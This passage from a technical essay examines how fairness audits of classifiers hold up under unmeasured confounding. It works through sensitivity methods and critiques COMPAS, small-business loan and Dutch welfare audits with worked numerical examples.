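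Expert models can also include features that discovery algorithms usually cannot handle, such as a hidden variable or a nonlinear equation. But the experts may all overlook the same possibility. Related methods for training fair models under a partly known graph also guard against the worst case among the graphs that remain possible, as in Chikahara (2026), *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, and Su (2026), *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*.

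### Correlated errors and a confounding budget

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, keep the graph fixed and vary the hidden confounding instead. Their example is a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. Race, A, affects both a student's earlier grade-point average, G, and their admission test score, L, and G also affects L:

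G = f(A) + ε_G

L = g(A, G) + ε_L.

The error terms ε_G and ε_L correspond to the background terms in Bob's equations. If a hidden factor such as the quality of a student's school affects both G and L, the errors will be correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues use this correlation, p, to represent hidden confounding.

The data cannot determine p, because for each value there are equations that fit about equally well. The researchers therefore choose a confounding budget, p_max, which is the largest correlation they are willing to consider, and look for the worst result within it. For a given p, they proceed as follows:

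1. Fit Model A, which assumes independent errors, and train a predictor that uses only the errors inferred by this model. If Model A is right, the predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit Model B, which has the same graph but a correlation of p between the errors.
3. Treat Model B as the truth and use it to generate each student's counterfactual grades and test score.
4. Infer the errors from those counterfactual records with Model A, run the predictor on them, and compare the result with the student's original prediction.

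The measure of unfairness is the average squared difference between the two predictions:

CFU = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(ε̂ᵢ) − f(ε̂ᵢ′))²,

where f is now the predictor, and ε̂ᵢ and ε̂ᵢ′ are the errors inferred from the actual and counterfactual records.

With two variables, the worst case occurs at the limit of the budget, so the auditor only needs to try a series of values for p. With three or more, the auditor cannot just set every correlation to the maximum, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if ε₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with both ε₂ and ε₃, then ε₂ and ε₃ cannot be uncorrelated with each other. If ε₁ is equally correlated with both, they can be uncorrelated only when that correlation is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore adjust all the correlations step by step in whichever direction increases the unfairness. This search can stop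 at a local maximum, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones did. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misspecification of the model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. A second experiment, which predicted the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from three measures of job satisfaction, gave a similar curve.

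In both experiments, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary models, one of which used race. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the "unfairness" of the ordinary models didn't involve counterfactuals. It was the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's on the real data, so an ordinary model could get a high value just by being more accurate.

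### Why the law school curve is so flat

The flat curve probably has a simple explanation, which Bob's file can illustrate. The true equations for income and debt were

I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I

D = 0.8 − 0.5I − 0.2N + U_D.

Suppose now that parents' wealth, which nobody recorded, gives U_I and U_D a correlation of −0.5, and that the two terms have the same spread. An auditor who ignores this and regresses debt on income and nationality gets a coefficient of −1.0 for income instead of −0.5, and −0.1 for nationality instead of −0.2. Both are wrong, but the errors cancel out in the total effect of nationality on debt:

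true: −0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.3

estimated: −1.0 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3.

If Bob had been an immigrant, his debt would have been 0.50 under both sets of equations. The hidden confounding leaves the total effect unchanged because nationality shares no hidden cause with income or debt.

The same algebra applies to the law school predictor. If the errors are normal with a constant spread and the equations are flexible enough, the errors inferred under Model A do not change when a student's race is switched in Model B, so the measured unfairness should be zero for every value of p. Much of the unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured may come from the fitting procedure, which penalizes large coefficients and distorts the two models differently. Their results are therefore weak evidence that counterfactual fairness withstands hidden confounding in general.

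The correlation matters much more once the auditor separates fair from unfair paths. In the earlier example, the auditor treated nationality's direct effect on debt as fair. Bob's income fell to 0.7, his debt rose to 0.30, and the black box, 0.5 − 0.4I + 0.3D, raised his fraud score by 0.11. With the wrong coefficient of −1.0, his debt rises to 0.40 and his score rises by 0.14. Kilbertus and colleagues described how to extend their method to such path-specific questions but did not test the extension.

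### Finding the correlation that overturns a verdict

An auditor can turn the method around by starting from the verdict and looking for the smallest correlation that would change it. Take the audit that found an unfair change of 0.14. If the errors have a correlation of p, the effect of income on debt that fits the data is

b(p) = −1.0 − 0.87p / √(1 − p²),

where 0.87 is the spread of debt left unexplained by the regression, relative to the unexplained spread of income. The unfair change in Bob's score is then 0.08 − 0.06b(p). The 0.08 comes directly from his lower income, and the rest comes through his debt.

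| Assumed correlation | Effect of income on debt | Unfair change in Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.14 |
| −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| −0.61 | −0.33 | 0.10 |
| −0.94 | 1.33 | 0 |

If the regulator tolerates changes of up to 0.10, a correlation of −0.61 is enough to overturn the verdict. The unfairness would disappear entirely only if the correlation were −0.94 and higher incomes considerably increased people's debts. Few experts would believe that, so the conclusion that the model is unfair to some extent is much more secure than the conclusion that its unfairness exceeds the limit.

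Most experts have little intuition for a correlation between error terms, so it helps to restate it as a share of variation explained. If a single hidden factor caused the correlation of −0.61 and affected both variables equally strongly, it would have to explain 61% of the variation in income that nationality leaves unexplained, and 61% of the corresponding variation in debt. A labour economist can compare these shares with what parents' wealth explains in studies that recorded it.

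### Hidden causes linked to the sensitive attribute

If a hidden factor is related to A itself, even the estimate of the total effect can be wrong. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow a hidden factor to link A with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects without assuming linear equations or additive errors.

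The width of the bounds depends on a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which is at least 1. For a yes-or-no attribute, their condition amounts to

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | z) / odds(A = 1 | z, u) ≤ Γ,

where z stands for the recorded confounders and u for the hidden factor. In words, learning the hidden factor can change the odds that someone belongs to a group by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2 and half of the people with a given z are immigrants, the hidden factor can move that probability to anywhere between 33% and 67%.

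To derive their bounds, Schröder and colleagues first split each effect into parts that the data determine and parts that would require an intervention on A to determine. They then find the highest and lowest values that Γ permits for the second kind, and recombine the parts. Rho and colleagues calculate their bounds from the causal graph without a parameter like Γ.

A simplified case shows how the bounds work. Suppose a share μ of immigrants have a partner in debt, and the auditor wants to know how many locals would have had one if they had been immigrants. Without hidden confounding, the answer is μ. With it, any hidden type of person may be up to Γ times as common in one group as in the other, so the share lies between

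the larger of μ/Γ and 1 − Γ(1 − μ), and

the smaller of Γμ and 1 − (1 − μ)/Γ.

Suppose 40% of immigrants and 20% of locals have a partner in debt, and the black box adds 0.30 to the fraud score of anyone who does.

| Γ | Locals who would have had a partner in debt as immigrants | Average change in locals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 32% to 50% | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 27% to 60% | 0.02 to 0.12 |
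| 2 | 20% to 70% | 0 to 0.15 |

The estimate of 0.06 remains positive until Γ reaches 2, the least confounding that could explain away the finding. When the strength of the confounding is unknown, Schröder and colleagues recommend raising Γ until the bounds include zero. Below that point, the auditor may be unsure of the size of the effect but still knows its direction.

The auditor's task is easier when they can query the classifier freely. The classifier's output depends only on its inputs, so hidden factors can affect it only through the file, and only the mediators and confounders need bounds. The direct effect needs no bounds for people whose files the auditor has, because the auditor can measure it exactly by changing only the nationality field on a real file. The general formulas of Schröder and colleagues still give a range for the direct effect in this case, because they treat the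 mediators as uncertain for everyone.

### Simulated data and prison sentences

Schröder and colleagues developed the bounds mainly to train fairer models. They simulated 20,000 people in each setting and compared three neural networks: a standard one, one trained to be fair assuming no hidden confounding, and one trained to keep the worst-case bounds close to zero. The table shows the bounds for a setting where a hidden factor affects both A and the outcome. The last column gives the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

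| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Fair without hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

The spurious effect was close to zero for all three networks. The third network had the best bounds, but it was trained to minimise them. At the next confounding level, its ranking accuracy fell to 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the standard network. A network that has learned almost nothing can pass a fairness test because it treats everyone nearly alike.

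The simulation also confirmed that the bounds contain the true effects if Γ is large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden confounding were wrong. The test may not have been demanding, because the equations as printed give the hidden factor an average equal to the "confounding level" and a variance of only about 0.02. Raising the level therefore changes how common each group and outcome is, but hardly changes how strongly the hidden factor links them. At every level, the odds of belonging to a group differ by only about 30% between someone whose hidden factor is average and someone whose hidden factor is two standard deviations away.

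Schröder and colleagues used real data from a survey of prison inmates in the United States to predict the sentences of drug offenders. Race was the sensitive attribute and prior convictions were the mediator. They treated the criminal history of the offender's family and the offender's citizenship as hidden confounders, and set Γ to 2. The standard network tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones. The network trained for the worst case predicted similar lengths for both, but its mean squared error was about 50% higher (4.96 against 3.24).

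Similar predictions for the two groups are closer to demographic parity than to proof that race has no effect. The data may also hide part of the problem. The survey covers only prisoners, so it misses anyone fined or put on probation for the same offence, and the researchers limited sentences to one year. If courts give non-white offenders longer sentences, this limit removes some of the largest differences.

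### Who decides how much confounding is plausible

Neither the correlation p nor the parameter Γ comes from the data, so somebody has to judge whether the value that overturns a verdict is realistic. Kilbertus and colleagues leave this to domain experts. Unlike the choice of fair paths, the strength of a hidden factor is a question of fact, and people who know how the records were produced, such as caseworkers, labour economists or criminologists, are best placed to answer it. The developer and the auditor both have a stake in the answer, so neither should decide it alone.

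Experts need something to compare the number with. Schröder and colleagues point out that researchers often assume a hidden factor is no stronger than a recorded one, or than some multiple of it. For example, the auditor can leave education out of the data and see how much including it would have changed the odds of being an immigrant. If the odds change by a factor of at most 1.3 for nearly everyone, a hidden factor would have to be considerably stronger than education to reach the Γ of 2 that explains away the finding about partners in debt.

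A finding of no unfairness needs the same scrutiny, and can be more sensitive to hidden confounding. Suppose 20% of both groups have a partner in debt, so the audit finds no indirect effect. With a Γ of only 1.5, the true average change in locals' scores could be anything from −0.02 to 0.03. If the regulator's limit is 0.03, moderate confounding is enough to cast doubt on the finding.

The comparison with recorded variables can fail when a confounder is missing from the data for a reason. Schröder and colleagues give the example of a bank that must not discriminate against immigrant workers. Race may be related to both immigrant status and credit history, but many countries forbid lenders to record it. The strongest confounder may then be unrecorded, and no recorded variable would be a reliable guide to its strength.

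## Audits on court and welfare records

In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, published the risk scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with parts of their court records. Researchers have audited this dataset many times since, and their causal audits have reached very different conclusions.

The scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rates people from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. No question asks about race, but others ask about things such as whether a parent was ever in jail. Northpointe (now called Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, has kept the exact calculations secret. Auditors have the recorded scores but cannot submit invented profiles,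 and the public data include only a few of the inputs. The criticisms and recalculations below are new unless credited to a source.

### An interval instead of a single number

Rho and colleagues designed a method for auditors in this position. It looks for causal models that could have produced the records, scores included, and has four steps:

1. Infer the graph with Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a search algorithm that can explain a correlation by a hidden common cause as well as by an arrow. It usually leaves several graphs open.
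2. Discard the graphs that conflict with background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects a person's race.
3. For each remaining graph, draw thousands of complete causal models that fit the data, and calculate the effect of interest in each one.
4. Pool the results and report the range that covers the middle 95%.

The third step has to allow for hidden factors of any kind, which sounds unmanageable. But Rho and colleagues prove that if every observed variable has a limited number of values, a hidden variable with a limited number of states can reproduce both the data and the effect. The number of states they use is

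K = d + 1,

where d counts the possible combinations of values of the observed variables that the hidden causes connect, together with those variables' direct causes. Four yes-or-no variables have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so 17 states are enough.

We can think of the states as types of people. In the earlier example, where 50% of locals and 50% of immigrants have a partner in debt, there are four types: people who would have a partner in debt under either nationality, under neither, only as locals, or only as immigrants. Many mixes of these types fit the same two percentages, so the method explores different mixes with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly assigns each person a type that fits their file and then re-estimates how common each type is. For COMPAS, Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000.

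The resulting interval is not a strict limit, because it can leave out values that fit the data perfectly. In the debt example, any switch rate from 0% to 100% fits the data, but if the sampler treats all those rates as equally likely, the middle 95% runs from 2.5% to 97.5%. More data would not help, because the interval depends on how the sampler weights models that fit equally well. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

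A test of the method used 50,000 simulated observations of four yes-or-no variables, which were a sensitive attribute, a confounder, a mediator and an outcome. The true graph had no hidden confounding, but the graph search could not rule it out, so the fitted model included two hidden variables with 22 states each. The 95% intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. This is encouraging, but one dataset is not enough to estimate how often the intervals miss, and the simulation did not include the hidden confounding that the method is meant to handle.

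### COMPAS scores by race, age and sex

For the COMPAS audit, Rho and colleagues made every variable binary. A score above 5 counted as high. They compared African-American defendants with all others, people over 30 with younger people, and men with women. The possible mediators were whether the charge was a felony and whether the defendant had more than two prior offences on record.

The table gives the 95% intervals in percentage points. The total gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of high scores.

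| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effects here are for the reverse change, for example from over 30 to under 30, so the total gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect.

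For age, the table suggests that people over 30 would have received high scores more often if they had been younger but had the same record. Rho and colleagues conclude that being older directly lowers the score, but their other estimates make this less certain. The interval in their text for a change from under 30 to over 30 is −23.5 to 0.1 points, which just includes zero. When they averaged the direct effect over everyone instead of one age group, the interval was −0.4 to 9.8 points, which is mostly on the other side of zero.

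Some of the width of the age intervals also seems to come from imprecise sampling, rather than from what the records leave undetermined. The total gap can be calculated directly from the records, so a model that fits them should reproduce it to within a few points. The actual gap for age is −20 points, but the sampled models imply gaps from −34 to −14.

The results for the average effect of sex are inconclusive, possibly because effects in opposite directions cancel out. For women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women with a felony charge and more than two prior offences, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 percentage points.

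Rho and colleagues found no direct path from sex to the score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had argued in 2023 that COMPAS overrates women's risk because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. If so, using sex as an input could make the score fairer, much as adding race corrected the car insurer's prediction.

### A racial gap with no causal effect

The zeros for race follow from the graph, where only hidden common causes connect race with the criminal record and no chain of arrows leads from race to the score. Changing a defendant's race therefore changes nothing else, and Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Under this graph, any score calculated from the charge and the criminal record would have met that criterion, however much a long record raised it.

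The graph also makes the spurious effect easy to calculate. If race has no effect on anyone's score, then Y(a₀) is simply the actual score Y, so

P(Y(a₀) = y | a₁) − P(Y(a₀) = y | a₀) = P(Y = y | a₁) − P(Y = y | a₀).

The right-hand side is the total gap. COMPAS gave high scores to about 49% of African-American defendants and 23.5% of others, a difference of 25.4 points. With about 7,000 defendants, the ordinary margin of error for this difference is roughly 2 points either way, which is also about the width of the published interval. The narrow interval for race is therefore not evidence that the method can estimate counterfactuals precisely, because it had no counterfactuals to estimate here.

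Rho and colleagues describe the result as the increase in risk that a non-African-American person would have faced if they had been African-American. That description conflicts with their graph, in which the person's score would have stayed the same. The spurious effect compares two groups of people, not one person under two races.

They nevertheless argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair. If the outcome were actual reoffending, a common cause such as the area where people live might explain the gap without any unfairness. But an algorithm can use a person's postcode, or infer it from other answers, in ways that disadvantage African-American defendants. This is a good reason to investigate COMPAS further. However, counting the spurious effect as unfair amounts to requiring demographic parity, which an auditor can check without a causal model.

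### Three classifiers trained on the same records

Valério and colleagues used the resampling method described earlier to audit their own classifiers on the Broward County records. They kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants and trained three classifiers on 4,920 of them to predict who would reoffend within two years. The inputs were age, sex, the severity of the charge, the number of prior convictions and three counts of juvenile offences. Race was not an input. They call the legitimacy of predicting reoffending dubious and say they chose the task because researchers often use it.

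The graph search required that race, age and sex come before all other variables and that none of the three affects another. The 100 resamples produced 352 graphs. The table shows the average switch rates for 1,230 other defendants, with the range for the middle 95% of graphs in brackets.

| Classifier | Caucasian to African-American: low-risk predictions that become high-risk | African-American to Caucasian: high-risk predictions that become low-risk |
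|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7% to 42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7% to 37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8% to 28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2% to 28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5% to 29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4% to 41.7%) |

The first column means that between 27% and 42% of the Caucasian defendants with a low-risk prediction would have received a high-risk one if they had been African-American.

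The range for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, has zero width, probably more because of the classifier than because of the evidence. Convictions come in whole numbers, and decision trees place their cut-offs between them. If a defendant has 2.6 convictions in the counterfactual file under one graph and 3.4 under another, a tree with cut-offs at 2.5 and 3.5 treats the two files alike. A larger error shared by all the graphs would still change the result.

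The linear equations could be one such error. They add the same number of convictions to every Caucasian defendant's file. Suppose 40% of each group has no convictions, and the group averages differ by two because a minority of African-American defendants have very long records. The linear model would then give two convictions to every Caucasian defendant with a clean record. A model that preserves ranks would leave those records clean. If many defendants have few or no convictions, the linear model could greatly overstate the switch rate.

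### Why the two audits disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers audited different systems. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, while the classifiers of Valério and colleagues use seven entries and predict reoffending directly. But this can't explain why Rho and colleagues found a causal effect of zero, since under their graph the seven-entry classifiers would also show little or no causal effect of race. The more important difference is how the two graphs connect race with the criminal record.

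To isolate that difference, suppose a model flags everyone with more than two prior convictions, and that this group includes 50% of African-American defendants and 25% of other defendants. Suppose also that being African-American never reduces anyone's number of prior convictions.

| | Race affects the record | Hidden causes affect both |
|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants flagged | 50% | 50% |
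| Other defendants flagged | 25% | 25% |
| Unflagged others who would be flagged if African-American | 33% | 0% |
| Spurious effect | 0 points | 25 points |

The records and the audited model are the same in both columns, but the first auditor would report serious discrimination and the second would report none, because their causal models differ by one link. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023) warns that even slight differences between causal models can change conclusions about discrimination.

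The choice of search algorithm contributed to each result. Valério and colleagues used one that assumes no hidden common causes, so once they had placed race first, it could represent a correlation between race and convictions only as an effect of race. FCI can also represent such a correlation as the result of hidden causes, and in the final graph for race, hidden causes account for all of it. Rho and colleagues designed their method to combine several graphs, but for COMPAS they used only one per attribute. Adding a graph with an arrow from race to prior offences would have tested how much their zeros depended on omitting that arrow.

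Rho and colleagues' COMPAS graph has no arrow from race to prior criminal record, but there are good reasons to include one. In the example they use to introduce their method, race affects prior records because a judge may treat the same act more strictly when the defendant belongs to a particular race. Omitting the arrow from the COMPAS graph assumes that being African-American has never affected anyone's chances of arrest or conviction in Broward County, which is hard to believe.

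But race and criminal records probably have hidden causes in common. Parents pass on their race, and their circumstances affect where their children grow up and how often those children meet the police. An auditor could follow Helwegen and colleagues in treating parents' race as part of the child's race, which would count some of the spurious effect as an effect of race. Whether to do this depends partly on what "if this person had been African-American" should mean, so better data alone will not settle it.

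An auditor can use the bounds of Schröder and colleagues for the part that is a question of fact. In the invented model, hidden causes could explain the whole gap if learning them changed the odds that a defendant is African-American by a factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5, at least 33% of the other defendants would still be flagged if they were African-American, up from 25%. In a county with segregated housing, learning a person's neighbourhood could easily change the odds by more than a factor of 2. The records therefore do not establish either Valério and colleagues' switch rates or Rho and colleagues' zero.

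### Adjusting for recorded differences

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, audited COMPAS without a causal graph. They used three methods to compare the scores of Black people with those of other people with similar recorded characteristics. Weighting gives more influence to kinds of people underrepresented in one group, until the groups have similar characteristics. Matching pairs similar people and drops the rest. A causal forest uses many decision trees to divide people into sets with similar characteristics and estimates the effect of race within each set.

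The estimates ranged from 0.124 to 0.190. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret them as risk scores 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar people, but the unit is unclear. If the estimates are in points on the ten-point scale, 0.19 is only about 5% of the average score of 3.6. If they are differences in the probability of a high score, the gap is 12 to 19 percentage points, which would be much more serious.

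Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables includes no prior convictions. Without them, the comparison cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of a longer record. The list also includes a recommended level of supervision, which appears to follow from the COMPAS assessment itself. If they adjusted for that, they may have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure.

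The sample is also smaller than the dataset's 60,789 rows. The rows divide equally between three types of score (recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court), so there are probably about 20,000 assessments with three rows each. Treating every row as a separate person would make the margins of error too small.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data and compared its predictions with the original scores. COMPAS rated Black people as high-risk 2.07 times as often as it did others, while the regression did so 2.66 times as often. They take this as evidence that common AI models amplify the bias in their training data. It also means that when auditors use a substitute for a classifier they can't access, the substitute can exaggerate a disparity in the original. The regression matched COMPAS's high and low ratings less often for Black people (81%)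 than for others (90%).

Much of the exaggeration may come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose COMPAS gives high scores to 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the substitute's only input is each person's group. Its most accurate predictions are "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second, so a gap of 20 points becomes one of 100. An auditor can reduce this problem by using the substitute's predicted probabilities instead, which in this example would be 60% and 40% and reproduce the original gap.

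### Comparing firms with their peers

Matching can also be used to audit individual decisions. In *Peer-induced Fairness* (2024), Fang, Chen and Ansell combine counterfactual fairness with a comparison between peers. They applied the method to loans for small businesses in the United Kingdom to test whether a model treats micro-firms, the smallest businesses, worse than comparable larger ones. The model was a logistic regression they had trained on survey data, not a bank's own system.

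They report that the model discriminated against 41.51% of micro-firms, treated 2.48% fairly and privileged 56.40%. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100.) Because so few firms get the same treatment as their peers, a model with no overall bias would still leave about half of the micro-firms worse off than their peers and half better off. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the model favours micro-firms more often than it disadvantages them.

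As a placebo comparison, the auditor could also compare each larger firm with other larger firms and count how many do worse than their peers. If the share is also around 40%, the result for micro-firms reflects ordinary variation between businesses.

Using real peers avoids sending the black box unrealistic files, but the auditor still needs causal assumptions to decide who counts as a peer. The obvious peer can be wrong, as an immigrant with the same income was for Bob. For example, if being small lowers a firm's revenue, a larger firm with the same revenue may be doing unusually badly for its size. An auditor who considers revenue a legitimate reason to refuse a loan could still compare the two firms.

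### Dutch welfare records

Helwegen and colleagues attempted the most ambitious of these audits, using the autoencoder method on 94,274 profiles of people in the Netherlands who had received social welfare. Half of these people had been convicted of receiving it unlawfully. The black boxes were a logistic regression and a random forest that predicted these convictions. Helwegen and colleagues built both models for research and state that nobody uses them in practice.

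The sensitive attribute was whether a person had a western or non-western background, based on where they and their parents were born. The positive label meant that a municipality had demanded repayment after a conviction. Everyone else was labeled lawful, although some had presumably broken the rules without being caught. A conviction stops a person's benefits and so changes their income. To keep this change out of the inputs, the researchers used personal data from before January 2015 and convictions from after it.

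This audit failed the accuracy check described earlier. Accuracy was 67% on real files but fell on generated files to 57% for the logistic regression and 54% for the random forest, so Helwegen and colleagues reported no fairness scores for these data.

The researchers were right to stop there. Because half the sample had convictions, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The logistic regression was 17 points better than guessing on real files but only 7 points better on generated ones, where the random forest was 4 points better. The generated files had therefore lost most of the information that made the classifiers useful. If the researchers measured both accuracies on the same people, regenerating the files must have changed at least 10% of the logistic regression's decisions and 13% of the forest's, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of decisions that change. A switch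 rate of that size could therefore have come from reconstruction alone.

Another of their experiments helps locate the problem. They trained new predictors on different parts of the causal model, hoping to find one that was both fair and accurate.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Gap between ethnic groups in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables (Z) | 54.7% | 1.9 points |
| Z and base variables | 58.6% | 2.3 points |
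| Z, base variables and adjusted resolving variables | 58.4% | 2.2 points |
| All variables except ethnicity | 66.8% | 3.6 points |
| All variables | 66.8% | 5.1 points |

A generated file contains only what the decoder can infer from Z, the base variables and ethnicity. A predictor trained directly on Z and the base variables was right only 58.6% of the time, so the black boxes could hardly have done much better on generated files. The main weakness seems to be that Z retained too little about each person. To fix this, the autoencoder would need to store more in Z, because a more precise decoder would still lack that information. Storing more, however, increases the risk of storing traces of ethnicity as well.

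The sampling may also violate the method's assumption that the hidden factors, Z, are independent of ethnicity. Helwegen and colleagues selected people by outcome to get equal numbers with and without convictions. If ethnicity and Z both affect convictions, this selection can make the two correlated in the sample even if they are independent among welfare recipients as a whole. An auditor could correct for this by weighting people according to how common convictions are in the full population.

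One of the inputs was the number of a person's parents who came from abroad, which is almost part of the definition of the sensitive attribute, so giving the black box a separate field for ethnicity would add little. The autoencoder must change this entry correctly when it switches someone's background, or the audit will miss one of the most direct ways the classifier could discriminate. Checking the accuracy of each generated entry separately, starting with those closest to ethnicity, would show whether the autoencoder does this.
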